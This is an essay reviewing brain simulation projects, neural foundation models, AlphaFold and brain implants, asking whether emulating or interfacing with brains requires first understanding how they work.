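Nobody has a complete wiring map of any mammal's brain, so anyone who simulates a mammal's cortex has to guess most of the connections. The Blue Brain Project, which the neuroscientist Henry Markram founded at the Swiss university EPFL in 2005, set out to simulate a rodent's brain as a step towards simulating a human one. Its staff filled a virtual block of rat cortex with neurons of 60 shapes and tuned their ion channels to match recordings from brain slices. Software placed a possible synapse wherever one cell's axon came close enough to another's dendrite, then deleted most of these so that the density agreed with experiments. The largest version, from 2024, has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses.

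The block's spontaneous activity resembled that of living cortex. It also responded realistically, to within milliseconds, when the staff imitated the signals that a moving whisker sends to the brain. But the staff had filled gaps in the rat data with measurements from mice, older animals and other parts of the cortex, and had replaced input from the rest of the brain with random noise. They recreated five laboratory experiments but had used two of them to calibrate the block. They also tested it with whisker signals even though it represents a part of the cortex that does not specialise in whiskers.

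Yves Frégnac, a critic cited by Zanichelli and colleagues, objected that such a brain is "realistically connected in the statistical sense" but does not follow the wiring of any real animal. Because different wirings can produce the same activity, a property called degeneracy, realistic activity doesn't show that the connections are right.

Markram said in 2009 that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years, and in 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project largely on the strength of that vision. *The fly in the digital machine* (2026) puts its funding at $1 billion, which was roughly the original plan, but actual spending was about €600 million. In 2014, some 750 neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising how the project was run and how narrow its science had become. Independent reviewers largely agreed, and the project replaced its leadership and moved towards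 building shared tools. When it ended in 2023, it had not simulated a human brain, but it had produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, an online research platform and personalised brain models that may help surgeons treat epilepsy. Markram's Blue Brain project closed at the end of 2024.

The simulation failed partly for lack of data. In 2013 nobody had mapped even a cubic millimetre of human cortex, and no theory could have made up for that. Moser's complaint that the project had no clear hypotheses points to a second problem. Blue Brain's staff could check whether the block's activity looked like real activity, but not whether the block performed its function, because nobody could say precisely what that function was.

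### Larger simulations

The Allen Institute in Seattle chose a smaller target for which it had better data. In 2020 its researchers modelled one column of the mouse's visual cortex, with about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by a ring of 179,000 simpler ones. They adjusted the connections layer by layer until the firing rates matched recordings from the same part of the brain. When they showed the model moving stripes, its different classes of neuron favoured particular directions, much as real ones do. Independent experiments confirmed some of its predictions about wiring. In 2023 researchers found that the model produced the wrong pattern of electric currents across the layers, and they corrected it by changing connection strengths and adding feedback from other regions. The modellers thus learned about the cortex by building a model, finding a fault and repairing it, as in the loop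 that Ahissar described.

In November 2025 the institute and its Japanese partners simulated a whole mouse cortex, with about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 regions, on the supercomputer Fugaku. They had to infer most of the wiring from statistics, because the largest piece of mouse cortex that anyone has mapped in full detail is a cubic millimetre. The run showed that computers can handle models of this size, but not that the simulated cortex can see or remember anything.

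The same is true of the largest simulation so far. In 2024, according to Schons, researchers at Fudan University in China used 14,000 graphics processors to simulate 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain. They estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers' own brains, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses on average, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. The model ran at 1/120 of real speed, so five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours.

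### Missing data and missing theory

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a shortage of data limits brain models more fundamentally than a shortage of computing power. The shortage is worst for recordings of living brains:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped in full detail | Single neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | The whole nervous system | About half |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, with corrections still under way in 2025 | About 80% of the brain |
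| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | The whole brain and nerve cord | Mainly those in the upper third of the brain |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million, all near the surface |
| Human | About 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain | Tiny samples, in hospital patients |

Mapping is getting cheaper. The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent work on small animals costs about $100. Mouse neurons are larger and more branched, and correcting the software's mistakes alone costs about $1,000 per neuron. Schons calculates that to map a whole brain for $1 billion, the total cost per neuron would have to fall to $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that manual corrections to a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Software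 has since reduced that work by a factor of about 80, and Schons now thinks a first mouse connectome might cost between $100 million and a few hundred million dollars.

Researchers can take years to slice and photograph a dead brain, but they have to record a brain's activity while it is alive and working. Brain tissue also scatters light so much that microscopes can't pick out single cells more than about 1.5 millimetres down. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that nobody will record every neuron in a mammal's brain in the foreseeable future. They suggest studying worms, flies and fish to learn how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its behaviour, and then applying those rules to the maps of larger brains.

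This plan depends on understanding the brain's components, or at least on a predictive model that can substitute for that understanding. Nobody has shown that rules from a fly or a fish will hold in a mouse. The first good test may come from a zebrafish larva. Researchers at Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus recorded about 70,000 of its neurons while it behaved, then scanned the same brain with an electron microscope. They could use the data to test whether the method Beiran and Litwin-Kumar tried on artificial networks also works on an animal.

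A theory of what the whole brain computes would have prevented few of the failures in simulating worms and flies. It would not have supplied the synapse strengths that BAAIWorm's makers needed, or the resting firing rate of each neuron that Shiu and colleagues needed. For these animals, researchers mostly lack a theory of the nervous system's parts. They won't necessarily learn which biological details an emulation needs by collecting more of the same data.

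System-level understanding matters more for judging the result. The field has no agreed test of a successful emulation. The Carboncopies Foundation proposes checking whether a digital fly has the same internal compass as a real one, the activity that tracks which way the fly is facing. As with the lobster's stomach circuit, researchers can propose that test only because they already know what the compass circuit does.

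In May 2026 the Allen Institute reported estimates that full emulations of a zebrafish larva and a fruit fly were three to eight years away. Schons guesses that a convincing mouse emulation will cost about a billion dollars and arrive in the 2030s, and that a human one will cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s, though he says the human date could be off by 20 to 50 years. He doubts that AI will greatly speed up the whole process, because much of the work is handling tissue.

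Schons expects the first emulations to be generic rather than copies of individuals, because their makers will have to pool data from many animals. Pooling is risky because a neuron with average settings may behave unlike any of the neurons that were averaged, as Marder found with model neurons.

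## Systems produced by training instead of design

Lappalainen and colleagues left 734 values in their fly model to be set by training. In most modern AI, training sets nearly everything, often hundreds of billions of numbers, and the engineers start without a wiring diagram. This is the futurists' best evidence that people can build something that works without knowing how it works.

### How training works

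Take a model with one adjustable number, or weight, *w*. The model multiplies its input *x* by *w* to predict an answer. Suppose *x* is 2, the right answer is 6, and *w* starts at 1. The model predicts 2, which is off by 4, and squaring that gives an error *E* of 16. Calculus then gives the slope of the error, meaning how fast *E* changes as *w* changes. Here the slope is −16, so a larger *w* would reduce the error, and the training program moves *w* a little in that direction:

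*w*(new) = *w* − *η* × d*E*/d*w*

With a step size *η* of 0.1, *w* rises to 2.6 and the error falls to 0.64. After a second step, *w* is 2.92 and the error is about 0.03. Training is moving *w* toward 3, although nobody gave the program that value.

This procedure is called gradient descent. A large network has billions of weights, but the program can calculate all their slopes together, and it repeats this over a vast number of examples. The makers have to supply the examples, a measure of error and a network flexible enough to fit the data, but they don't have to know the rule that connects inputs to answers. After training, they can work out the rule from the network if it has one weight, but usually not if it has billions.

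In self-supervised learning, as Serre and Pavlick explain, the program hides part of the data and the model learns to fill it in, so people don't have to write out the right answers. For text, the hidden part is often the next word. A "foundation model" is a large network that has learned from broad data in this way and that people can adapt to many tasks. Researchers have started to train similar networks on recordings of brain activity.

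### A trained model of mouse vision

In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the activity of neurons in the mouse visual cortex. They recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice, which watched videos while standing on a treadmill with their heads held still. A microscope picked up light from a protein that glows when a neuron is active.

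The network has four parts. One uses the position of the mouse's eyes to calculate what it sees, and another processes its running speed and the width of its pupils. The largest part, the core, turns the video into a set of visual features. A "readout" then combines those features to predict the activity of each neuron. The team trained a single core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice.

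To test the core on new mice, the team kept it fixed and fitted only the other three parts of the network to each animal. The score was the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, scaled so that a perfect model would score 1 despite the noise in the recordings. With the shared core, the network needed less than 30 minutes of data from a new mouse to score above 0.65. Networks trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour.

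The network also worked on images unlike its training data, which was all natural videos. With 16 minutes of video data from a new mouse, it scored above 0.55 on moving patches of stripes. The team also used the network to estimate each neuron's preferred orientation. For the most selective neurons, half of the estimates were within 4° of the real value.

The trained network's weights even contained some information about anatomy, although the network was never given anatomical data. A simple program could use each neuron's readout weights to guess which of 11 cell types the neuron belonged to. It was right 32% of the time, compared with 9% by chance.

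A core can carry over to new animals partly because patterns of activity across many neurons are similar from one animal to the next, according to The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work*. A network can therefore learn the shared patterns once and then needs only a little data to learn how each new animal's neurons take part in them.

The network's internal workings, though, are not much like a mouse's. In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) studied it as a physiologist would study an animal, by showing it moving patterns and recording the responses of its artificial neurons. One group of neurons in the early layers responded strongly to every pattern and had no counterpart in the retina. The readout got its accuracy from many specialised features, not from anything biologically plausible. The paper calls the network only a "partial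 digital twin". As with the lobster's stomach circuit, very different internal settings had produced similar output.

The network also could not replace the cortex it models. It needs data on a mouse's eye movements, running and pupil size, either live or from a recording. It covers only excitatory neurons in part of the visual system, and Wang and colleagues point out that their mice were only watching, not using what they saw to do anything.

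### Predicting human brain scans

To study human brains, researchers mostly have to use functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue, each containing thousands of neurons. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin et al., 2026) describes TRIBE v2, a network that predicts fMRI responses to films, sounds and text. Three existing AI models turn the video, audio and words into numbers, and TRIBE v2 learns to predict the scan from those numbers. Meta, which released TRIBE v2 in March 2026, calls it a "digital twin of human neural activity".

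The data consist of over 1,100 hours of scans from 720 people. The team trained the basic model on only 25 of them and kept the other 695 for testing. TRIBE predicted the average response of each new group better than the scans of most individual members did. On the best data, its predictions correlated with the group average at about 0.4, twice the figure for a typical member. This accounts for about 16% of the variation, though some of the rest is noise that no model could predict.

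The team also repeated some classic experiments on TRIBE instead of people. When given pictures of faces, places, bodies and written words, it predicted strong responses in the brain areas that neuroscientists already associate with each category.

In the early visual cortex, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points in the field of view, and each half of the view goes to the opposite side of the brain. An independent check, *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (Strawa, 2026), found neither pattern in TRIBE's predictions. The predictions also lacked the auditory cortex's similar map of pitch. TRIBE did locate the brain's motion area correctly. Of the 1% of points on the cortex predicted to respond most to motion, 22% were in that area, which covers only 0.42% of the surface.

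Strawa had predicted the missing map of visual position before running the test. TRIBE averages the video features over the whole picture before making predictions, which discards information about where things were, and training can't recover it. Training sets the weights, but people still choose the structure, and a poor choice can rule out a well-known feature of vision. The missing map of pitch is harder to explain. Strawa suggests that it may come from the training audio, which was mostly speech and film sound.

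Stanford plans to collect far more data. Natalia Mesa reports in The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) that the Stanford Digital Brain Project will scan roughly 100 people for a total of about 14,000 hours over five years. Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford would not disclose the amount. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten planned campaigns. In the first, people watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. The project combines fMRI, which locates brain activity well, with magnetic sensors that track its timing.

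d'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge that one of TRIBE's limits is that it treats the brain as a passive observer, and the tasks should help with that. It is harder to guess how much the extra hours will help. d'Ascoli and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising with the logarithm of the hours of data per person, so each doubling brought about the same gain. Their most thoroughly scanned volunteers had about 67 hours each, and Stanford's will average 140, only about one more doubling. More data also won't let fMRI pick out single neurons, which an emulation at the level most of Sandberg and Bostrom's experts expected would have to include.

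People who train these models also need to know how the data were measured. The Transmitter's *AI can’t solve the brain without data that fit together* gives the example of a small voltage where the fluid in an electrode meets the fluid around a cell. If uncorrected, it shifts a measurement by 10 to 15 millivolts, and laboratories often don't report whether they corrected it. A network could learn this difference between laboratories as if it were a difference between cells. When one group accounted for such differences in method, its accuracy at identifying types of neuron rose from 48% to 81%.

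### Does prediction lead to understanding?

Several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars on models of this kind, and neuroscientists disagree about what they will learn from them. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports an exchange in *The Journal of Neuroscience* between Bing Wen Brunton, who helped make the digital sphinx, and Patrick Mineault. They debated whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it, and whether explaining it requires modelling the body. The sphinx shows why the body matters, since its fly body walked realistically with another animal's nervous system.

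Serre and Pavlick doubt that prediction is enough. They grant that the mouse network's weights partly match real anatomy, but say this doesn't reveal how the cortex computes. They also discuss Centaur, a model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. In some cases Centaur stayed accurate without any information about the task because it relied on regularities in the sequence of choices. People can't do an experiment that way, so Centaur must sometimes reach the right answers by a different method than people use. Pavlick told The Brown Daily Herald that "there's two things we don't understand instead of one thing", meaning the brain and the model.

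A second black box is easier to study than the brain, because researchers can record every unit, alter any weight and run the same test a million times. Serre and Pavlick describe experiments in which researchers gave a language model the word "good" and got it to produce "bad" or the Spanish "bueno" by adding a particular set of numbers to its internal activity. Serre and Pavlick suggest looking for similar arithmetic in recordings of human brains. If researchers find it, the understanding will have come after the model, whereas premise 1 requires it to come first.

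Mariya Toneva writes in The Transmitter that a language model's success at predicting brain activity is rarely enough to show why the model resembles a brain. For example, models trained only on text can predict how the auditory cortex responds to speech. Toneva's team had to find and alter the relevant parts of a model to investigate why.

A builder may not care about explanations for their own sake. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* concedes that a trained model that suppressed seizures would be welcome even if nobody could explain it. But the essay argues that understanding is also useful in practice, because it carries over to new situations. Its example is research on models that predicted simulated orbits without learning Newton's laws. When Keyon Vafa and colleagues adapted such a model to work out the force of gravity, it gave different laws for different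 parts of the data, so nobody could use it to send a rocket to the moon.

How well a trained model handles situations outside its training data seems to me the most important question for replicas, because a copied brain would soon meet situations that nobody had recorded. Results so far are mixed. The mouse network did well on images it had never trained on, but TRIBE failed at something basic that its makers had not tested.

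The essay's claim that AI models have not learned to explain is too strong. In the experiment with the simulated zebrafish, a language model wrote short programs that people could read, and when it had the right list of connections, it recovered much of the true circuit.

### Protein folding as a test case

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and for decades nobody could reliably predict the shape from the sequence. In his 2010 post against Kurzweil, hosted on Freethought Blogs, Myers called solving this problem "an essential first step" towards deriving a brain from the genome. He clearly thought a solution was a long way off.

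Ten years later AlphaFold, a network trained by the company DeepMind, could predict most protein shapes accurately. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the work, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. But AlphaFold came with no theory of folding or, in the words of the essay in The Transmitter, "no explanatory model a human can internalize or reason from".

Biologists became able to predict protein shapes without first having a theory of folding. In 2010, many people would have found it reasonable to argue that the theory had to come first, though Myers did not quite argue that. Other problems in biology that seem to need a theory may also be solvable without one.

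AlphaFold's makers, however, built some knowledge of chemistry and geometry into the network and used the Protein Data Bank, a public collection to which crystallographers had added known structures in a standard form for decades. They could also check predictions against measured structures.

AlphaFold's success was also narrow, because it predicts the finished shape of a protein but not how the chain folds into it. Knowing the shape is not enough to tell what a protein such as RHEB, Myers's example, does in a cell. In a note at the end of his post, Myers allowed that a brain simulator need not imitate every protein, but he insisted that its makers would need to understand how the molecules work. AlphaFold raises the possibility that they would only need to predict what the molecules do, though nobody can yet do that for a whole neuron.

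### AI as a functional substitute

By late 2026, trained models can converse about almost any subject. The strongest often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the companies that make them. They have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Their abilities are uneven, and they sometimes confidently state falsehoods. But they are functional substitutes for the brain in a large range of mental work, although nobody had a theory of how the brain does that work when they were built.

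Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superhuman AI would be extremely dangerous, argue that people could build it without understanding intelligence. *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives two reasons. AI researchers have come a long way with gradient descent, which doesn't require them to understand intelligence, and natural selection produced human intelligence without any understanding. Yudkowsky and Soares add that understanding may help in practice but can't be a requirement.

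Evolution shows that intelligence can arise without an intelligent designer, but not that people can produce it in a reasonable time. Human brains evolved from the first nervous systems over hundreds of millions of years, through selection among an enormous number of animals. A critic could therefore argue that engineers who don't understand intelligence will need about as long.

Gradient descent is a better example than natural selection because it is much faster. Natural selection uses very little information from each animal, roughly whether it survived and how many offspring it had. Gradient descent calculates, for every weight in the network, which direction of change would reduce the error. Machines trained this way also already exist, so the argument no longer depends on an analogy.

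Defenders of the understanding-first argument could answer that AI researchers did learn from the brain. The artificial neuron, which adds up weighted inputs, is a crude imitation of a real one. According to The Transmitter's essay, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's discovery of visual neurons that respond to lines at particular angles inspired convolutional networks, which engineers used for much of computer vision. This is a fair point about history, and brain research may well have saved engineers years.

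Convolutional networks drew on Hubel and Wiesel's work on the visual cortex, but this doesn't show that their designers needed to understand the brain. Hubel and Wiesel explained some early steps of vision, not how people recognise a face or follow an argument. Most foundation models now use the transformer, which has largely replaced convolutional networks and owes much less to the visual cortex. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) describes the two fields as having taken divergent paths, and a 2025 Quanta Magazine article is headlined *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*.

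Current AI refutes premise 1 for functional substitutes if the premise requires system-level understanding of the brain. It also refutes the version about prediction, because engineers could not predict what people would write before they built language models, and training produced that ability. The version about parts is almost as weak, since engineers used only a rough simplification of a neuron and ignored almost everything else biologists know about neurons. These refutations cover only the tasks machines can already do, and a critic may still doubt that training will extend to the rest. Kassan expressed a similar doubt about ordinary language in 2006 and was wrong.

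### Why copying a brain is different

None of these systems is a copy of a brain. Training rewards a network for its output, so any internal arrangement that gives the right output will do. That is fine for a substitute, since a customer who wants a program debugged doesn't mind if the machine does it in an inhuman way. But the makers of a brain emulation are trying to reproduce the internal arrangement itself.

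A network trained on one of the two hypothetical circuits with the same wiring diagram, using only stimuli from 0 to 10, could reach zero error on those stimuli and still be badly wrong at a stimulus of 20. To do better, its makers need other measurements, and they need to know enough about neurons to choose them.

Copying a particular person is even harder. Like the language model trained on a diary, a network cannot reliably reproduce memories that left no trace in its training data, and most of what a person remembers never appears in their writing or in a brain scan.

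Futurists could reply that AI will help indirectly, by doing the neuroscience. It already traces neurons in electron microscope images, and it may later design experiments and propose theories. If an AI works out how the brain functions, people might build an emulation without understanding the brain themselves. But this would still meet the requirement in premise 1, because the AI would have understood the brain first.

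Researchers could also hope for a counterpart to AlphaFold, a network that takes in a connectome and predicts how the living brain would have behaved. AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 proteins whose sequence and shape were both known. The equivalent for brains would be an animal whose neurons researchers had recorded and then mapped. The mouse Wang and colleagues used for their work on cell types is a partial example, with recordings from more than 70,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre of cortex and a map of some 500 million synapses in the same tissue. The zebrafish larva from Harvard, Google and Janelia is another. Researchers would probably need many more such pairs of recordings and maps to train a network that could predict a new animal's behaviour from its connectome alone.

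## Devices that already work with living brains

More than a million people have received cochlear implants, according to the Broad Institute's *2026 Merkin Prize in Biomedical Technology awarded to pioneers* (2026), and other implants steady tremors, move cursors and turn attempted speech into text. These devices work even though nobody yet knows how the brain works, so the understanding-first argument, taken literally, is plainly false. The makers of a neural interface don't have to predict a whole brain's behaviour from its connectome, because the user's own brain still does most of the processing. They do need to know some things, but what they need to know differs a good deal between devices.

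### Cochlear implants

In a healthy ear, sound vibrates a membrane inside the cochlea, the spiral organ of the inner ear. Hair cells along the membrane turn the vibration into signals in the auditory nerve. High notes move one end of the membrane most and low notes the other, so the brain can partly tell pitch from which nerve cells are active. Most severe deafness comes from lost or damaged hair cells, but some of the nerve cells behind them usually survive. Dorman and Wilson (2004), in *The Design and Function of Cochlear Implants*, explain how an implant stimulates those cells directly:

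1. A microphone above the ear picks up sound.
2. A processor splits the sound into frequency bands (16 for one of their patients) and tracks how the loudness of each band rises and falls.
3. A transmitter sends this information through the skin to a receiver in the bone above the ear.
4. The receiver sends pulses to a row of electrodes inside the cochlea. Low bands go to the end that normally responds to low notes, and high bands to the other end.

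Designers of cochlear implants had to know the cochlea's map of pitch and which features of speech a listener needs. They did not know how the brain recognises words, and they were misled by what they did know about speech. In Dorman's voice, the vowels of "bat" and "bought" differ by only about 150 hertz in one frequency peak, so researchers assumed an implant would need a very large number of frequency bands. When Dorman and a colleague played simplified speech to people with normal hearing in a quiet room, the listeners needed only four bands to understand 90% of the words in simple sentences.

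Experts in hearing were among the strongest doubters of cochlear implants. Blake Wilson, in an article for EMBS, a society of biomedical engineers, quotes the physiologist Rainer Klinke, who declared in 1978 that "from a physiological point of view, cochlear implants will not work" and was later delighted to have been wrong. Early results gave him some support, since in 1988 only about one user in twenty could hold a normal conversation without lip-reading. The following year, Wilson's team developed a way of sending brief pulses to the electrodes one after another, where some earlier devices had driven all the electrodes at once. By 1995, most people with the latest processors could be expected to score above 80% on easy sentences.

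*Celebrating the one millionth cochlear implant* (2022) reports that average scores for sentences heard in quiet are 70 to 80%, and that scores for people with one implant have not improved since the early 1990s. Raising them further may require better knowledge of how electrodes and nerve cells interact, though making the implant useful did not.

### How patients learn to hear with an implant

A cochlear implant replaces thousands of hair cells with at most about two dozen electrodes, and it sounds terrible at first. One recipient writes in *The Experience of Adult-Onset Hearing Loss and Adaptation to a Cochlear Implant* (2025) that the audiologist's voice was flat and robotic, and that sounds seemed to be frying in bacon grease.

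Users improve with practice. *Predictors of Early and Long‐Term Sound Quality Ratings* (2025) followed 339 adults who took a test of single words. They averaged 12.5% correct before surgery, 33.5% after one month, 46.2% after six months and 50.8% after a year. Learning probably accounts for much of the later gain, but perhaps not all of it, because audiologists also adjust the devices during the first months and the tissue around the electrodes changes.

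Users also learn a new map of pitch. Clinics commonly use a standard table to assign frequencies to electrodes. *Imaging-based frequency mapping for cochlear implants* (2023) points out that this table ignores where the electrodes sit in a particular patient's cochlea. A low voice may therefore reach nerve cells that used to respond to higher notes. *Longitudinal Correlation of Frequency-to-Place Mismatch and Postoperative Speech Perception Outcomes* (2026) found that this mismatch was most strongly linked to poor speech perception scores three months after activation, and less so later, which fits the idea that the brain adjusts.

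The brain's adjustment to a cochlear implant has limits. Dorman, Natale and colleagues studied five people with an implant in one ear and normal hearing in the other, who could compare the sound in each ear (*Upward Shifts in the Internal Representation of Frequency Can Persist*, 2022). The implants delivered sounds one to two octaves too high, and some of the shift in what they heard could persist for three years. Age also matters. Dorman and Wilson report that children born deaf who get an implant in their first or second year can learn spoken language at a normal or nearly normal rate, while those who get one after age seven do less well, perhaps because vision and other senses have taken over the unused parts of the cortex.

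Nobody designed the brain that a cochlear implant works with, and nobody can predict well how it will respond. Ollermann, Böscke and colleagues (2025), in *External Validation and Extension of a Cochlear Implant Performance Prediction Model*, note that results vary considerably and that reliable prediction is still a challenge. Cochlear implants therefore show that builders can make a device that works with a brain before they can reliably predict how that brain will respond.

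### Deep brain stimulation

The inventors of deep brain stimulation knew even less about why their device worked. A surgeon places thin electrodes in a small structure deep in the brain and connects them to a pulse generator under the skin, usually in the chest. Doctors then adjust the strength and rate of the pulses until the patient's symptoms ease. The treatment is mostly for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease.

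Deep brain stimulation dates from 1987, when Alim-Louis Benabid put electrodes into the thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain, to treat severe tremor. He chose the spot because surgeons had already treated tremor by destroying tissue there. According to *Evidence of Neuroplastic Changes after Transcranial Magnetic, Electric, and Deep Brain Stimulation*, Benabid found that 30 to 50 pulses per second did not reduce the first patient's tremor and caused tingling and muscle contractions, but that the tremor improved dramatically above 100.

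Researchers first thought that deep brain stimulation silenced nearby neurons, because it had much the same effect as destroying or numbing the tissue (*Mechanisms of DBS*, 2025). Later recordings didn't fit that theory. *Nonlinear dynamics and multiscale mechanisms of deep brain stimulation* (2026) explains that pulses can quieten a neuron's cell body while activating its axon, and that stimulating the subthalamic nucleus, a common target, can increase firing in a structure where the theory predicts a decrease. In 2025, *Deep brain stimulation in globus pallidus internus travels to thalamus* still described the mechanism as "poorly understood". Doctors have used the treatment for almost four decades, even though the first explanation of how it works was at best incomplete.

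The benefits of deep brain stimulation are substantial, but they shrink over time. *10-year clinical outcomes of subthalamic nucleus versus pallidal deep brain stimulation* (2026) enrolled 156 people with Parkinson's disease who had electrodes in one of two brain targets. Two years after surgery, their movement scores without medication were 35 to 40% better than before. After seven years the gain was about 17%. At ten years it was 33% for one target and 22% for the other, but only 77 patients still had data and the smaller gain could have been due to chance. Parkinson's gets worse over time and stimulation doesn't stop it, so a shrinking benefit doesn't mean the implants are failing. In *Long term improvement in quality of life in Parkinson's disease*, Au, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied another group of 387 patients. The group's average score on a questionnaire about daily life, where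 lower is better, fell from 35 to 24 in the first year and was back up to 30 by the third.

Because doctors don't know the mechanism, they have to do a lot of tuning. Sahar, Pintér and colleagues (2025), in *Travel distance may have a negative impact on the outcome*, found that among patients who lived more than 50 kilometres from their clinic, the 74 who attended the desired number of follow-up visits had a better quality of life than the 54 who attended fewer. This may be partly because healthier people find it easier to travel. Surgery carries a risk of bleeding and infection, and current that spreads to neighbouring fibres can slur speech or cause tingling.

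Newer devices adjust some of their own settings. *At home monitoring of chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease* (Cui, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes how they record a brain rhythm called beta, which tends to be unusually strong when Parkinson's symptoms are bad, and change the stimulation in response. The designers needed to know that the rhythm goes with the symptoms, but not why. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (2026) cites a pooled analysis in which this approach improved movement by about 34% over constant stimulation. That analysis combined 19 studies with fewer than 15 patients each, and the first large trial at home began with only 68 people.

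### Fitting a speech decoder to one person

A speech interface records from the brain and doesn't stimulate it. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe one that a man with ALS used at home for 19 months. ALS destroys the nerve cells that control muscles, and it had left him paralysed and very hard to understand. In 2023, surgeons at the University of California, Davis put 256 electrodes into the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. The team then fitted a decoder to him:

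1. A screen shows a sentence, and he tries to say it while the electrodes record.
2. Software looks up the sentence's phonemes, the distinct sounds of English, in a pronouncing dictionary.
3. A network learns to turn the recordings into probabilities for 39 phonemes, a silence and a "blank" that separates sounds, updated every 80 milliseconds. Nobody has to mark when he attempted each sound, because training works out the timing.
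4. Language models turn the probabilities into the likeliest words, from a vocabulary of 125,000.

A toy decoder with two electrodes and two sounds shows how brain activity becomes output. Suppose that when the man tries to say "m", electrode 1 picks up 12 spikes on average and electrode 2 picks up 4. For "s", the averages are 6 and 10. For each sound, the decoder takes the differences between the new pair of counts and that sound's averages, squares them and adds them up. It then picks the sound with the smaller total.

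| The man attempts "m" | Counts | Distance from "m" | Distance from "s" | Decoder's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 11 and 5 | 1² + 1² = 2 | 5² + 5² = 50 | "m" |
| Next day, after the signals drift | 7 and 8 | 5² + 4² = 41 | 1² + 2² = 5 | "s" (wrong) |
| Next day, after adding 5 and subtracting 4 | 12 and 4 | 0 | 6² + 6² = 72 | "m" |

The last row imitates how the real decoder handles drift. After five or six new sentences, the decoder starts to learn a correction for that day and keeps adjusting in the background. It can learn from any sentence the man has marked as correct.

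Language models then correct many of the remaining mistakes. Suppose the decoder gives "pat" a probability of 60% and "bat" 40% in a sentence about a cricketer picking something up. If the language model rates "bat" as 49 times as likely as "pat" in that position, the system chooses "bat", since 0.4 × 49 is far more than 0.6 × 1. Some of the system's accuracy therefore comes from information about English and not from the man's brain.

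The designers had to know roughly where the brain controls the mouth and how English spelling maps onto sounds. The software counts the spikes near each electrode, so they did not need to identify which neurons fired them. The software also doesn't need a theory of how a person decides what to say.

Fitting a second decoder also let the man move a cursor by imagining hand movements, about as well as people with implants in the hand area can. The usual map of the motor cortex wouldn't suggest this, because the electrodes were in his speech area.

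### Speech and movement implants in daily use

At home, the man produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words per minute, up from about 6 when he typed with a head-controlled mouse. He used the system to talk with his family and to keep a full-time job. By his own strict ratings, 53% of the sentences were exactly right, he corrected another 13%, and 26% were mostly right.

Accuracy was higher in tests where he repeated sentences from a screen, but it depended on how he spoke. He had started by making sounds, then found that mouthing words silently was less tiring. Mouthing was also about 60% faster in the tests.

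| System | Words per minute | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 | 62 | 23.8% |
| University of California, San Francisco, 2023 | 78 | 25% |
| University of California, Davis, with sound | 31 | Under 1% |
| University of California, Davis, silent | 50 | 3.5% |
| Neuralink, October 2026 | 75 | 5.8% |

Even with only 3.5% of words wrong, about a third of eleven-word sentences would contain at least one mistake, if mistakes were independent. Card and colleagues later switched to a more accurate type of network and got 99.2% of words correct, but they acknowledge that accuracy in conversation was not consistently as high as in the tests.

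Neuralink's result comes from one person with ALS in the first week of use. IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the company plans to enrol about six people in the trial, which will mainly measure harm from the device or surgery over 12 months. 江流川 (2026), in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, notes that the company hasn't said whether 75 words per minute is a peak or an average, or whether the participant was reading set sentences. If the participant was speaking freely, this would be the most impressive result in the table. A rival company, Paradromics (2026), reported in September that its first participant had used a fully implanted device to answer open questions and talk to her grandchildren by phone.

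Neuralink is better known for cursor control, where software counts spikes as evidence for a direction. Reuters reported in January 2026 that 21 people had enrolled in its trials. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reported that 80 to 85% of the electrodes stopped giving a signal in the first recipient, and that about 400 of 1,024 worked in the second. The first recipient has nonetheless used the implant to play games and browse the internet, so controlling a cursor evidently doesn't require many neurons.

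Signals can also last. In the Davis participant, over 90% of the electrodes on each array still picked up spikes after 19 months. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* (2026) describes another person with ALS who used a simpler implant at home for about seven years. The Davis system has other drawbacks. Wires pass through the user's skin to a cart of computers, and carers need about 20 minutes to set it up each day.

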